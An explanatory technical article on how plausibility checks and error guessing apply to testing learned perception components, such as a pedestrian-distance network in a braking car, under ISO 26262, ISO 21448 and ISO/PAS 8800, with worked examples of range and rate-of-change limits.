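# Test design for machine-learned components in safety-critical systems: plausibility checks and error guessing

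## Why learned components are hard to test

Plausibility checks and error guessing are conventional engineering techniques for finding or containing software errors. A plausibility check tests whether an output is possible, given physical limits, earlier outputs or other sources of information. In error guessing, engineers derive tests from their knowledge of where similar systems tend to fail. Engineers apply both techniques to learned components in safety-critical systems, where a failure can injure or kill people. Examples include cars that brake automatically for pedestrians and trains that drive themselves.

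A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In systems that work from camera images, it is usually a neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by weighted links. The weights are the network's parameters, and a large network has many millions of them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) specification *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) defines machine learning as the process of optimising such parameters by computation so that the model's behaviour reflects the data.

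An object-detection network learns from labelled examples, without anyone writing down what a pedestrian is. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) describes how people annotate a large number of images, drawing a box around each object and giving it a class label. In outline, an algorithm then runs the network on the images, measures how far its output is from the annotations, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this until the difference on the training images is small.

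For example, a car might have a camera behind its windscreen. Ten times a second, a network reports the class of the object ahead (pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle), its image box (the rectangle of pixels that encloses it) and its distance in metres. The distance is a learned estimate, a quantity that a learned component outputs. The network infers it from image features that correlated with distance in the training data, because a single camera does not measure distance. A braking function, written as ordinary software, uses these reports to decide whether to brake.

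### No complete description of a pedestrian

Conventional testing starts from a specification, which states what the software must do for every permitted input. The braking function can have a specification, but Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that pedestrian recognition cannot, because rules only partly define a human category like "pedestrian" and examples have to supply the rest.

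It is hard to write a rule that identifies pedestrians. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this rule misses people in wheelchairs, people with one arm and people whose heads are hidden behind something. The looser rule "less than 8 feet tall" includes practically every pedestrian, but it also includes dustbins. The rule about limbs also depends on the terms "leg", "arm" and "torso", and a program that starts from pixels has no definition of those either.

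Salay and Czarnecki contrast two requirements, "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" and "detect obstacles within 10 meters". They hold that engineers could specify the second precisely and program it, using radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). That may be slightly optimistic, since a drifting plastic bag also reflects a laser. The requirements still differ, because detecting a solid object in the way is a matter of physics, whereas identifying it as a pedestrian depends on how people categorize things.

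Training data takes the place of the missing specification. The National Academies describe it as a specification that will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. A written specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, including ones that no engineer has imagined, whereas a training set covers only the cases in it. For all other inputs, engineers can only hope that the network responds sensibly, and sometimes it does not. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear, which fitted its training images well enough.

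Salay and Czarnecki assessed the verification and testing methods that a leading automotive safety standard recommends, weighting each by the strength of the recommendation. Without a specification, only about half of the methods in each group remained usable, even assuming that engineers could read and understand the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97 per cent of the testing methods remained usable. The lack of a specification therefore limits testing far more than the opacity of neural networks does, although opacity gets most of the attention and severely limits code inspection and similar methods.

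Opacity matters more once a test has failed. When a conventional program gives a wrong answer, a developer can find the faulty line and correct it. Wiesbrock (2026) explains in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that when a network mistakes a cat for a dog, no particular place in the code is at fault, and nobody knows what each of the network's many parameters means. Developers can add images and retrain the network, but that also changes how it handles other images.

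### The oracle problem

A test case consists of an input, its conditions, and a criterion for passing or failing. Testers call the source of the expected answer an oracle. The specification is the oracle for the braking function, which must request braking when given a pedestrian at 15 m. For the camera network, the input is an image, and someone has to know the pedestrian's actual distance. The oracle problem is the difficulty, or impossibility, of establishing the expected answer. ISO's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) call it the main challenge in testing such systems.

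A person who looks at an image can usually tell whether it contains a pedestrian, but hardly anyone can confidently judge that the pedestrian is 17 metres away. To check a network's distance estimates, testers therefore need a second instrument, such as a lidar, that recorded the scene at the same moment. Its measurement serves as the ground truth, the value the testers treat as correct when they check the estimate. In the ISO specification of 2025, ground truth is a value attached to the data, and the term does not imply a match with the real world. If the lidar sits half a metre further back than the testers believe, every distance in their set is off by half a metre, and a perfect network will look slightly wrong.

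Ground truth is also expensive, and most images lack it. The example network produces ten reports a second, or 36,000 in an hour of driving. A manufacturer can record thousands of hours, but it cannot have people check each frame, and in a customer's car nobody is available to supply the correct answer.

The problem is older than machine learning. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) traces it to Weyuker's 1982 work on "non-testable" systems and describes one remedy from that work, which is to run several systems built to the same specification on the same input and compare their outputs. The paper also lists non-determinism as a cause, since a system that keeps learning can give different answers to the same input at different times. This applies to the camera network only if it keeps learning in use. If its parameters are fixed after training, it will give the same answer to the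 same image each time, but the testers still won't know whether 17 m was right.

Even when testers know the correct answer, a wrong output is not a defect in the usual sense, because developers judge learned components by statistical measures such as accuracy. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) points out that one unexpected output does not necessarily mean a bug. Wiesbrock argues that only a statistical evaluation over many test cases can show whether the component is good enough; one error in 10,000 cases might well be acceptable to everyone. That sounds right for image sorting, but in the example car it means three or four wrong reports an hour. These may come in succession, since images a tenth of a second apart look nearly alike and whatever misled the network in one is probably still there in the next. An error of 3 m also matters much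 more at 8 m than at 80 m. A pass criterion for a distance estimate therefore has to state how large an error is tolerable, and at what range.

Two testers can honestly report different statistical scores for the same network if their test images contain different mixes of classes. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94 per cent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86 per cent. If the test images match the ratio of cats to dogs living in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7 per cent.

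### Danger without a fault

Suppose a pedestrian is 15 m ahead and the network reports 30 m. The hardware may be faulty, for example because a memory cell flipped a bit. A programmer may have made a mistake, such as mixing up feet and metres in the code that passes the distance on. Or every part may work as built, but the pedestrian is crouching to tie a shoe and the training images showed hardly anyone in that posture. The network then responds to a figure half the usual height as it would to a standing adult twice as far away.

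In that last case the cause is a functional insufficiency, a limit of the design or the trained model that can cause harm even when nothing is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers functional insufficiencies, while a companion standard covers hardware and programming faults. According to the 2022 standard, functional insufficiencies could also be considered systematic faults, the class that includes programming errors, but it treats them separately because they call for different measures. For example, replacing the processor or reviewing the code would not prevent the failure involving the crouching pedestrian.

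A functional insufficiency can lie in a component's specification or in its performance. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the examples, respectively, of designers specifying too weak a braking level for some situation and an object detector missing too many obstacles. The distinction is less clear for learned components because the training data serve as the specification and also determine the performance.

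Engineers limit the problem by restricting the system to the conditions it is designed for, called its operational design domain (ODD). The National Academies give the example of a driver assistance system meant only for freeways, in daytime and in good weather. The system should refuse to operate outside those conditions, so testers need to cover only the conditions within the ODD.

A system can still fail in many ways within its ODD. A triggering condition is a real-world circumstance that exposes a functional insufficiency. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a car that uses a radar with a narrow field of view to keep its distance. In the harmless scenario, the limitation has no effect and the system works as intended. When a slower vehicle is ahead on a curve, the radar detects it late. The radar is the same in both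 scenarios, and a curved road may lie well within the ODD. Much of the work of testing a learned component is finding such conditions before the public encounters them.

### Choosing inputs and judging outputs

The braking function illustrates the standard ways software testers choose inputs. Suppose its specification requires it to accept distances from 0 to 200 m, reject all others as invalid, and request braking if the object is a pedestrian less than 25 m away.

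A requirement-based test checks one statement from the specification. For example, the tester inputs a pedestrian at 15 m and expects a braking request.

Equivalence classes are groups of inputs that the software should treat alike. This example has four: below 0 m (reject), from 0 m up to but not including 25 m (brake), from 25 to 200 m (do not brake), and above 200 m (reject). The tester picks one value from each class, for instance −5, 15, 100 and 250 m, and uses those four tests to represent every distance.

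Testers use boundary values, which are inputs at and beside the edges of the classes, because programmers often make mistakes there. At the edge between braking and not braking, the tester tries 24.9, 25.0 and 25.1 m. If the programmer wrote "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", the function will brake at 25.0 m, and the test at that value will reveal the mistake, which the tests at 15 and 100 m would have missed.

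All this transfers poorly to the network that supplies the distance. Testers can sort images into classes, such as pedestrians nearer than 25 m by day, and doing so keeps them from building a test set with no night scenes. But Salay and Czarnecki describe each class as a set of inputs meant to produce similar behaviour, and nothing in a trained network enforces that similarity. Two pedestrians at 15 m, one upright in a red coat and one crouching in a grey one, belong to the same class and can get very different estimates, so passing one test per class proves little about the rest of the class. Boundaries are even harder to test, because a colour image of 1280 by 720 pixels consists of about 2.8 million numbers and no requirement sets a threshold for any of them. The network does have boundaries where its answer changes abruptly, but nobody can tell in advance where they are.

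In error guessing, the tester chooses test inputs based on a suspicion drawn from experience. For example, a tester who suspects that the network overestimates the distance to crouching people collects or stages images of people crouching at measured distances. The requirements don't have to mention crouching, and the tester doesn't have to know how the network works inside.

Error guessing suits learned components fairly well, because training favours common cases and, as the National Academies note, leaves more mistakes in the less common ones, which is where an experienced tester will look. The resulting tests are deliberately unrepresentative, so failing 30 of 100 of them does not mean that the network fails 30 per cent of the time on the road. Wiesbrock's two testers disagreed about the cats and dogs for the same reason. The technique also cannot find a failure that nobody suspected.

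A plausibility check evaluates outputs rather than choosing inputs, and it can do so without ground truth. If the network reports a pedestrian at 28 m and then at 13 m a tenth of a second later, the car and the pedestrian must have closed at 150 metres per second, or 540 km/h, so at least one report is wrong. In the deployed car, such a check can run on every report and reject an impossible one before the braking function acts on it. In a test, the same check can serve as the pass criterion for unlabelled recordings, which partly addresses the oracle problem.

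A plausibility check is only a partial answer because it can show that an estimate is wrong but never that it is right. If a crouching pedestrian is 15 m away and the component reports 30 m, the error may pass the check, since both distances are possible and the estimate can change smoothly from one report to the next. A tester who suspected that the component misjudges the distance to crouching people would catch this error by testing that case and comparing the estimate with the distance measured on the ground.

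## What safety standards ask for

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Part 6, which covers software, includes plausibility checks among the mechanisms that engineers build into the software to detect errors while the car is running, and error guessing among the methods that testers use to derive test cases before the car goes on sale.

Salay and Czarnecki assessed how well each software requirement in the 2011 edition suits a learned component. Table 4 of that edition lists six mechanisms for detecting errors: range checks on inputs and outputs, plausibility checks, detection of data errors, an external monitoring facility, control flow monitoring (confirming that the program's steps run in the intended order) and diverse software design, in which differently designed programs do the same job. Table 11 lists four methods for deriving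 test cases for a software unit, the smallest piece of software that engineers test on its own. The methods are analysis of requirements, equivalence classes, boundary values and error guessing.

Testing finds faults so that developers can repair them, while a plausibility check is meant to keep the faults that remain from causing harm. If a tester finds that the camera network estimates crouching pedestrians to be twice as far away as they are, the developers can add images of crouching pedestrians to the training data and retrain the network. A check in the car can only reject the estimate, and the car then has to operate without it. The check is also software, with thresholds that may be set badly, so it needs its own test cases.

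ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) replaced the 2011 edition and restructured it, so the table numbers above belong to the older text. Clause 7 still covers software architecture, but clause 9 now covers unit verification instead of unit testing. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide published by the British standards body BSI, lists the methods for deriving test cases in the 2018 version of clause 9. They are the same four, but the last is worded as "error guessing based on knowledge or experience". The longer wording makes clear that a guess needs a basis, such as a past failure or a known weakness of the sensor.

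ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in November 2024 and is developing a revision. The main changes ISO lists for the 2018 edition include trucks, motorcycles, semiconductors and cybersecurity, but not machine learning.

### Integrity levels

ISO recommends methods more or less strongly depending on the risk. Early in development, engineers list hazards, such as the car failing to brake for a pedestrian or braking hard on a motorway for no reason. They rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises and how well the driver or others could avert the harm. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Some hazards instead get the label QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality procedures are enough.

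The engineers then write a safety goal for each hazard, and every requirement they derive from that goal inherits its level. If the goal of braking for pedestrians has level D, the requirement on the network's distance estimate normally has level D too. Outputs that don't affect safety need less rigour. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a detector that produces both image boxes and class labels, where only the boxes matter for safety. In the example car, the braking function uses both the class and the distance, so both need the rigour of the goal's level.

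For each method and level, a table in the standard gives one of three marks: "++" for highly recommended, "+" for recommended and "o" for no recommendation either way. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reproduce the 2011 table for error handling, which covers what the software does once it has detected an error:

| Mechanism | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
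| Static recovery, such as repeating a computation | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation, which keeps the most important functions going | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

At level A, for example, engineers need no second, independent channel. At level D, ISO highly recommends one.

Developers have some freedom even when ISO marks a method "highly recommended". In the 2018 edition, ISO distinguishes consecutive entries (numbered 1, 2, 3) from alternative entries (1a, 1b, 1c). Developers must apply every recommended consecutive entry or justify using another method instead. For alternative entries, they choose an appropriate combination, preferring the more strongly recommended methods, and explain why it is sufficient. The combination may include methods that are not in the table, and a single method is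 enough if the explanation is sound. Notes and examples are only guidance, so developers don't have to use a technique that ISO names only in a note.

Hawkins describes the four methods for deriving test cases in the terms ISO uses for alternatives, with testers choosing an appropriate combination from the list. Under this reading, a manufacturer could omit error guessing and still comply if it could justify the omission. That would be difficult for a learned component, because the other three methods transfer poorly to a trained network.

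### Scoring the recommended methods

Salay and Czarnecki calculated from ISO's marks that only about half of the methods remain usable without a specification. They scored testing methods, which run the software, and verification methods, such as inspection, walk-throughs and formal proof, which examine the design or the implementation.

They took one condition at a time, such as the lack of a specification, and judged whether each method would remain usable under it. In their formula, C(m) is 1 if method m remains usable and 0 if it does not. R(m, a) is the strength of the recommendation at level a: 2 for highly recommended and 1 for recommended, so a method without a recommendation adds nothing. The score at level a is the usable weight divided by the total weight:

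S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The final score is the average of S(a) over the four levels.

The error-handling table above is not one of the tables they scored, but its marks can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose that some condition made only graceful degradation unusable. At level C the four weights are 1, 2, 1 and 1, and the three usable mechanisms account for 3 of the total of 5, so the score is 0.60. At level D they account for 4 of 6, or 0.67, and levels A and B also come to 0.67. The average is 0.65. A plain count would have given three out of four, or 0.75, but the weighting lowers the score more when a highly recommended method is lost.

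Their results were as follows:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification exists, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The standard deviation across the four levels was at most 0.03, so the results are much the same for level A and level D functions.

The camera network has neither a complete specification nor an implementation that people can interpret. Salay and Czarnecki did not score that combination, but their figures put bounds on it, assuming that a method that remains usable under each condition separately also remains usable under both together. Without a specification, testing keeps 0.52 of its weight. Being unable to interpret the network removes at most another 0.03, which leaves between 0.49 and 0.52. Verification keeps at most 0.26 and could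 lose everything. Engineers therefore have to rely mostly on testing for a network, with only about half of the recommended testing methods available.

These numbers measure the share of recommended methods that remain usable, not the share of faults that a team would find. A team might find most of the faults with one good method, or apply five usable ones and still miss the crouching pedestrian. Two researchers judged each C(m) as yes or no, although many of the methods fall somewhere in between. The 0.52 also assumes no specification at all, which is worse than what most engineers face, because they can usually write down something about the correct output.

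### Checks reach as far as the specification

Engineers can write a partial specification, a constraint that every correct output must satisfy. Salay and Czarnecki call a specification complete if it allows exactly one output for each permitted input, and partial if it allows at least one and possibly many. They express a partial specification as a precondition and a postcondition. If an input satisfies the precondition, the input and its output together must satisfy the postcondition. For the example car, the precondition might be that the image is sharp and bright enough, and the postcondition that the reported distance lies between 0 and 200 m.

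In one rewritten version of ISO's requirement on software safety requirements, developers of a learned component must produce a partial specification and a set of data requirements instead of a complete specification. The partial specification must be the strongest they can find, meaning the one that leaves the least for training to determine. The data requirements must ensure that the examples cover the possible inputs, with more examples where an error would be more dangerous.

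Salay and Czarnecki found that two of the six mechanisms for detecting errors, range checks and control flow monitoring, work for learned components without change. Diverse design also works if engineers vary the type of model or the training data. The other three, plausibility checks, detection of data errors and external monitoring, depend on a partial specification and cannot detect errors outside its scope. The postcondition above would catch a reported distance of 900 m but not the doubled distance to the crouching pedestrian, however rigorously the check was programmed.

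A partial specification can include several kinds of knowledge, some better suited than others to checking single outputs. An invariant is a requirement that a certain change to the input leave the output the same. For example, a pedestrian who appears one pixel further to the right is still a pedestrian. Context can also help, because a human figure in a shop window may be a mannequin. A statistical constraint, such as the known distribution of pedestrians' heights, can only show that a large collection of outputs looks wrong. It cannot rule out any single output, because unusually tall people exist.

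A constraint can also be wrong. In the 2017 paper, Salay and colleagues suggest filtering out false detections by requiring a pedestrian to be less than 9 feet tall. The 2018 report sets the limit at 8 feet. Both limits are reasonable, but a tall man with a child on his shoulders can come close to 8 feet, and a check that enforced the limit too strictly might discard two real people. Salay and Czarnecki rightly qualify their rule with the words "with high likelihood", but this means it does not quite meet their own definition of a constraint, which must hold for every correct output.

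Error guessing depends much less on a specification. Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in Part 6, 34 of which apply to single units. They sorted these 34 into techniques that work for learned components as they are, techniques that need adapting, and techniques that do not apply. For example, a rule against using a variable name twice does not apply to a trained network. They put error guessing in the first group because it is a black-box technique, meaning it uses only inputs and outputs.

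In their more cautious 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki hold that all four methods for deriving test cases start from a specification and apply to learned components if a partial specification is available. Requiring a specification is right for the analysis of requirements, but it seems too strict for error guessing, which needs a suspected error and a measured distance but no general rule about pedestrians.

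In the same report, Salay and Czarnecki apply the four methods to the requirements for the whole data set, including the training images, and not only to the tests. A suspicion that the network handles crouching people badly would then lead to more images of them in the training data, which is sensible. But if the same people, with the same idea of what crouching looks like, also collect the test images, the network may pass the tests by handling only the few postures they thought of. As a partial safeguard, Hawkins describes having people who took no part in development create the verification data.

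Both techniques also need an output that engineers can name. Some developers have trained a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, with no separate components for finding lanes or planning a path. Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage this approach, because the standard assumes a stable structure of components. Such a network doesn't output the distance to a pedestrian, so engineers can't check whether that distance is plausible. They could still check the steering command, but many commands are plausible on an ordinary road.

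### A mechanism designed for random faults

The 2011 table lists "plausibility check" without explaining it. AUTOSAR, a partnership of car makers and suppliers that standardises vehicle software, defines the term in *Explanation of Error Handling on Application Level* (2024) as a condition on one or more variables that the software can test while it runs. A programmer can write such a check as a simple if-statement.

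A check on a single value may test whether the value lies in a permitted range or whether it has changed too much since the last reading. A comparison tests several values against one another. For example, engine speed, vehicle speed and gear ratio must be consistent with one another, and they can be inconsistent even when each is within its own range. A comparison can show that there is an error without identifying which value is wrong.

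According to AUTOSAR, the checks detect wrong data and sometimes help to locate its source, but they don't generally detect errors in timing or execution order. They don't repair anything, so recovery requires a separate mechanism, such as a substitute value. AUTOSAR also warns that undocumented or outdated checks left in production code are a risk. The document describes what developers can use but doesn't require any of it.

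AUTOSAR's account mainly addresses random faults, such as a failing sensor or a disturbed memory cell, and leaves design faults to debugging. One safeguard it describes is to read a value twice and compare the readings. This works well against a brief electrical disturbance, but it misses errors that a learned component repeats. If the network mistakes a crouching pedestrian at 15 m for a standing one at 30 m, running it twice on the same image will give 30 m both times, and the comparison will pass.

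The checks can still catch some of these errors. As AUTOSAR notes, a design fault can look the same as a random one, and a check based only on values will reject an impossible distance whatever caused it. But engineers cannot assume that a check that has worked well against sensor faults will work as well against a network's mistakes. A broken sensor often produces absurd or frozen values, while a network that misjudges a scene tends to produce a value that would be normal in another scene.

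### Where ISO 21448 comes in

The network's trouble with crouching pedestrians is a functional insufficiency, so strictly speaking it falls under ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on the safety of the intended functionality, and not ISO 26262. Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes the system's nominal performance, which is how well it works when nothing is broken.

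Both standards apply to the same car. A plausibility check can serve both because it acts on the reported distance, regardless of what caused the error.

Salay and Czarnecki examined a draft of ISO 21448. The draft addressed performance limits during hazard analysis and safety concept design, mostly by suggesting classes of limitations to use as triggers in scenarios. It then called for particular tests of the whole vehicle and tests in the field. Choosing a known type of limitation and building a scenario around it is very close to error guessing, but on a larger scale. The draft had no equivalent of Part 6 of ISO 26262, which sets requirements for developing and testing the software itself.

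In 2018, ISO 26262 offered developers of learned components detailed methods for software but excluded the failures that matter most for a network. The draft of ISO 21448 covered those failures but offered little guidance below the vehicle level. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 includes annex material on machine learning, and ISO later addressed the topic in a separate document on artificial intelligence.

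### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), adapts or extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the parts of a vehicle that use AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue sooner than a full international standard. ISO 21448 concerns functions that rely on awareness of the surroundings, so unlike ISO/PAS 8800, it doesn't apply to an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance.

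According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to derive test cases for each AI component by best practice, including an appropriate combination of the four methods in clause 9 of ISO 26262-6. Error guessing is one of the four, and this is the most direct requirement to use it on a learned component in any of these documents. Each test case must have pass/fail criteria, and together the test cases must adequately verify the component's safety requirements within the specified range of inputs. Developers must test both the components that can run on their own and the integrated system.

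The binding requirement applies to the combination of methods, so error guessing has the same status as in ISO 26262. ISO names it as a suitable method, and a team that omits it should have a good reason. Under ISO 26262, a tester guesses where a programmer may have made a mistake, for instance at a distance of exactly 25 m. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers functional insufficiencies, so a tester can also guess at failures involving crouching people, low sun or wet roads.

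Developers usually judge networks by their average performance over many images, which fits poorly with the requirement for pass/fail criteria. Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 strictly on this point. Because units must achieve their specified functionality at every level from A to D, each failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment. A very low rate of random hardware failures is acceptable because nobody can eliminate them, but programmers can correct every software error on known inputs.

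A trained network almost always fails some of its tests, and its developers cannot correct one answer without affecting others. One way to handle this is to define a test case as a short recording instead of a single image, and to allow a stated number of bad frames. Hawkins gives a similar requirement in his example, where a detector must find stop signs in 95 per cent of frames at up to 80 metres. The tolerance has to come from an analysis of the whole vehicle, including how many good frames the braking function needs and how soon. Otherwise the team could set it at whatever the network achieves.

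Salay and Czarnecki would also require developers to analyse why a test passed or failed. A network can pass for a bad reason, like the system that recognised bears by the snow. This analysis is a useful precaution for tests from error guessing. If the network gives the right distance for all the crouching people in a test set, it may have learned to handle the posture, or the testers may have photographed everyone beside the same parked car, so that the network could use the car's known size to judge distance.

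According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to define sufficient measures to reduce the risk from errors of the AI components, and to support their choice with an argument. The measures can be in the architecture, the development process or both. The requirements don't name plausibility checks, but a check is one way to meet them. His example also includes an input check, a pre-processing step that can reject images that are too dark or too noisy before they reach the network. This check corresponds to the precondition of a partial specification.

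Another requirement connects the two techniques. Developers must identify cases in which the component does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them only for some inputs, and report them to the team responsible for the surrounding system. If error guessing confirms the problem with crouching people and retraining only reduces it, the testers must report this result. The system team must then decide whether to add a check against another sensor, lower the car's speed where people are likely to crouch, or narrow the operational design domain.

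ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how many guessed tests are enough or how tight a plausibility check should be. ISO explains that AI's uses are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The document instead concentrates on principles for a safety argument that each project must build for itself. This is defensible, but it leaves so much to the judgement of the manufacturer and its assessors that one company could follow the document faithfully with 50 guessed test cases and another with 5,000.

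### Guidance beyond road vehicles

ISO 26262 adapts a general standard, IEC 61508, to road vehicles. Salay and Czarnecki describe a similar approach to safety in aeronautics, railways and nuclear power, and they point out that aerospace shares the problematic assumption that developers start from a complete specification. Engineers building learned components for aircraft therefore face much the same gap as those building them for cars.

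ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives guidance on AI in safety functions in any industry but imposes no requirements. According to ISO's summary in its specification for road vehicles, the report classifies a system by usage level and technology class. The usage level describes what job the AI does. The technology class describes how far existing standards can be used to show that the technology is safe enough, given the complexity of the problem. Existing standards are sufficient for this in Class I, and a road vehicle component in that class needs only ISO 26262.

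ISO/PAS 8800 does not use these classes explicitly, but it adapts several of the report's ideas to cars, including its patterns for redundant architectures. It also covers both AI that provides a vehicle function, as the camera network does, and AI that serves as a safety mechanism. If engineers train another network to judge whether the reported distances are plausible, that network is a safety mechanism with its own safety requirements. Its developers have to derive test cases with pass/fail criteria and look for scenes in which it is likely to accept a wrong distance. A check that compares two numbers with an if-statement is ordinary software, which developers can specify completely and test at its boundaries.

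## Deriving physical limits for a learned estimate

The numbers in such an if-statement have to come from somewhere. For a learned component they come from the partial specification, whose precondition and postcondition Salay and Czarnecki combine in a formula:

∀I: I ⊨ pre ⇒ (I, F(I)) ⊨ post

I is any input, F(I) is the output for that input, ⊨ means "satisfies" and ⇒ means "implies". Software in the car can test both parts of the implication. If an image fails the precondition, the braking function should not rely on the distance, even if that distance looks normal.

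When the output is yes or no, engineers can state the constraint as a necessary condition, such as the 8-foot limit on a pedestrian's height, or a sufficient one, such as the rule about limbs, torso and head. If an object meets the sufficient condition and the network does not classify it as a pedestrian, the network has probably missed someone. Salay and Czarnecki also use the necessary condition as a fallback. When the detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the car treats the object as a pedestrian if it is under 8 feet tall. This rule would classify every dustbin as a pedestrian if applied to all objects, but it is tolerable for the few doubtful cases.

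Other constraints specify how the output must respond to a particular change in the input. Such a constraint is called an equivariant, or an invariant in the special case where the output must stay the same. For the camera network, doubling the image's size around its centre makes a pedestrian look twice as tall, so the reported distance should halve. If it falls from 40 m to only 33 m, testers can tell that at least one of the two estimates is wrong without measuring the true distance.

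A limit on how fast a distance can change relates two runs of the network, while the formula above covers one. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) extends the idea to any number of runs, k. The tester writes a precondition that relates several inputs, a short program that runs the model on them, and a postcondition for the results. The limit on change has this structure, with k = 2.

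Statistical constraints need many more outputs. If a fleet's combined reports imply an average adult height of 2.1 m in a country where the average is 1.7 m, the estimated distances are probably almost a quarter too long. Contextual constraints need a description of the surroundings. A rule that pedestrians must be within a set distance of the road works only if another component has found the road correctly.

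Engineers also have to connect the words in a constraint, such as "leg", to the pixels in an image, which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. If engineers train a network to find legs, the check has the same weakness it was meant to guard against. A partial remedy is a deformable part model, a wire-frame of connected body parts that software fits to the image. Developers still train it partly from examples, but people can inspect the wire-frame to judge which shapes it allows.

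Limits on a distance mostly avoid this problem, because quantities in metres, seconds and pixels can be checked without a detector. But a limit that applies only to pedestrians still relies on the network's own class label.

### Range

The simplest check compares one value with fixed limits. The braking function accepts distances from 0 to 200 m, but engineers can often justify a narrower range. If the distance is measured from the camera and the bonnet extends 1.5 m in front of it, nothing on the road ahead can be nearer than 1.5 m.

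The upper limit on estimated distance depends on what the camera can resolve. Suppose the camera's focal length, a measure of magnification, is 1,000 pixels. A person 2 m tall then appears 20 pixels high at 100 m. If the detector needs at least 20 pixels to recognise anybody, a pedestrian reported at 150 m would have to be at least 3 m tall, so the check can reject the report. The limit would be higher for vehicles because they are larger.

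A range check is cheap and rarely wrong, but it catches only absurd values.

### Rate of change

A check on the rate of change compares successive reports. Suppose the example car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) behind a vehicle that is stationary or moving in the same direction, and engineers assume that no vehicle exceeds 70 m/s (252 km/h). In a tenth of a second, the distance between them shrinks by 2.5 m if the vehicle ahead is stationary and grows by 4.5 m if it is travelling at 70 m/s.

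The readings themselves contain errors, so the limits need an allowance. Let v be the car's own speed, v_min and v_max the lowest and highest speeds of the vehicle ahead, Δt the time between the reports, and e the largest acceptable error of one reading. The change from distance d₁ to d₂ is plausible if

(v_min − v)Δt − 2e ≤ d₂ − d₁ ≤ (v_max − v)Δt + 2e

The error e counts twice because one reading may be too high and the other too low. With e = 1 m, the limits widen from −2.5 and +4.5 m to −4.5 and +6.5 m. A drop from 40 m to 31 m is a change of −9 m, so it fails the check.

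Each term in the formula rests on an assumption:

- The car must know its own speed. If the check allowed for any speed from 0 to 70 m/s, the limits before the error allowance would be −7 and +7 m, twice as far apart.
- The vehicle ahead must be going the same way. An oncoming vehicle at 70 m/s closes by 9.5 m in a tenth of a second, or 11.5 m with the allowance, so the jump from 40 m to 31 m would pass.
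- The time between reports must be the actual time. If one report goes missing while the car approaches a stationary vehicle, the next distance is 5 m shorter. A program that always assumed 0.1 s would reject it, although both readings were correct.

Engineers can set tighter limits for pedestrians. If no pedestrian moves faster than 10 m/s in either direction, the distance must change by −3.5 to −1.5 m in a tenth of a second, or by −5.5 to +0.5 m with the allowance.

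The check also needs a rule about which earlier value to use, and each obvious choice has a drawback. Suppose the 40 m report was wrong, the 31 m report is correct, and the vehicle ahead is stationary. If the program compares each report with the last accepted one, it rejects 31 m, then 28.5 m, then 26 m. The allowed decrease grows by 2.5 m each time, but so does the decrease from 40 m, so the program keeps rejecting correct distances until the car hits the vehicle. If it compares each report with the previous one, it raises one alarm and then accepts the correct values. But it would also accept wrong values after one alarm if 40 m was correct and the network had switched to a wrong value and stayed there.

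Some errors never produce a jump. If every report is 10 m too long, true distances of 40, 37.5 and 35 m are reported as 50, 47.5 and 45 m. The differences between reports are unchanged, so the check passes every report. A slow drift also passes. If the error grows by 0.5 m per report, it reaches 10 m after two seconds, although each step is well inside the limits.

A frozen value is even more dangerous. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s towards a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead, which it will hit in 1.6 seconds, but the network keeps reporting 40 m. The car would measure the same constant distance if the vehicle ahead were also moving at 25 m/s, so no limit on the rate of change can rule out the frozen value.

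For pedestrians, it helps to compare reports a full second apart. A person running away at 10 m/s is 15 m nearer after one second, so the reported distance must fall by at least 13 m after allowing for errors. A frozen report fails this test. It would pass over a tenth of a second, because the allowance for errors is larger than the smallest true change in that time.

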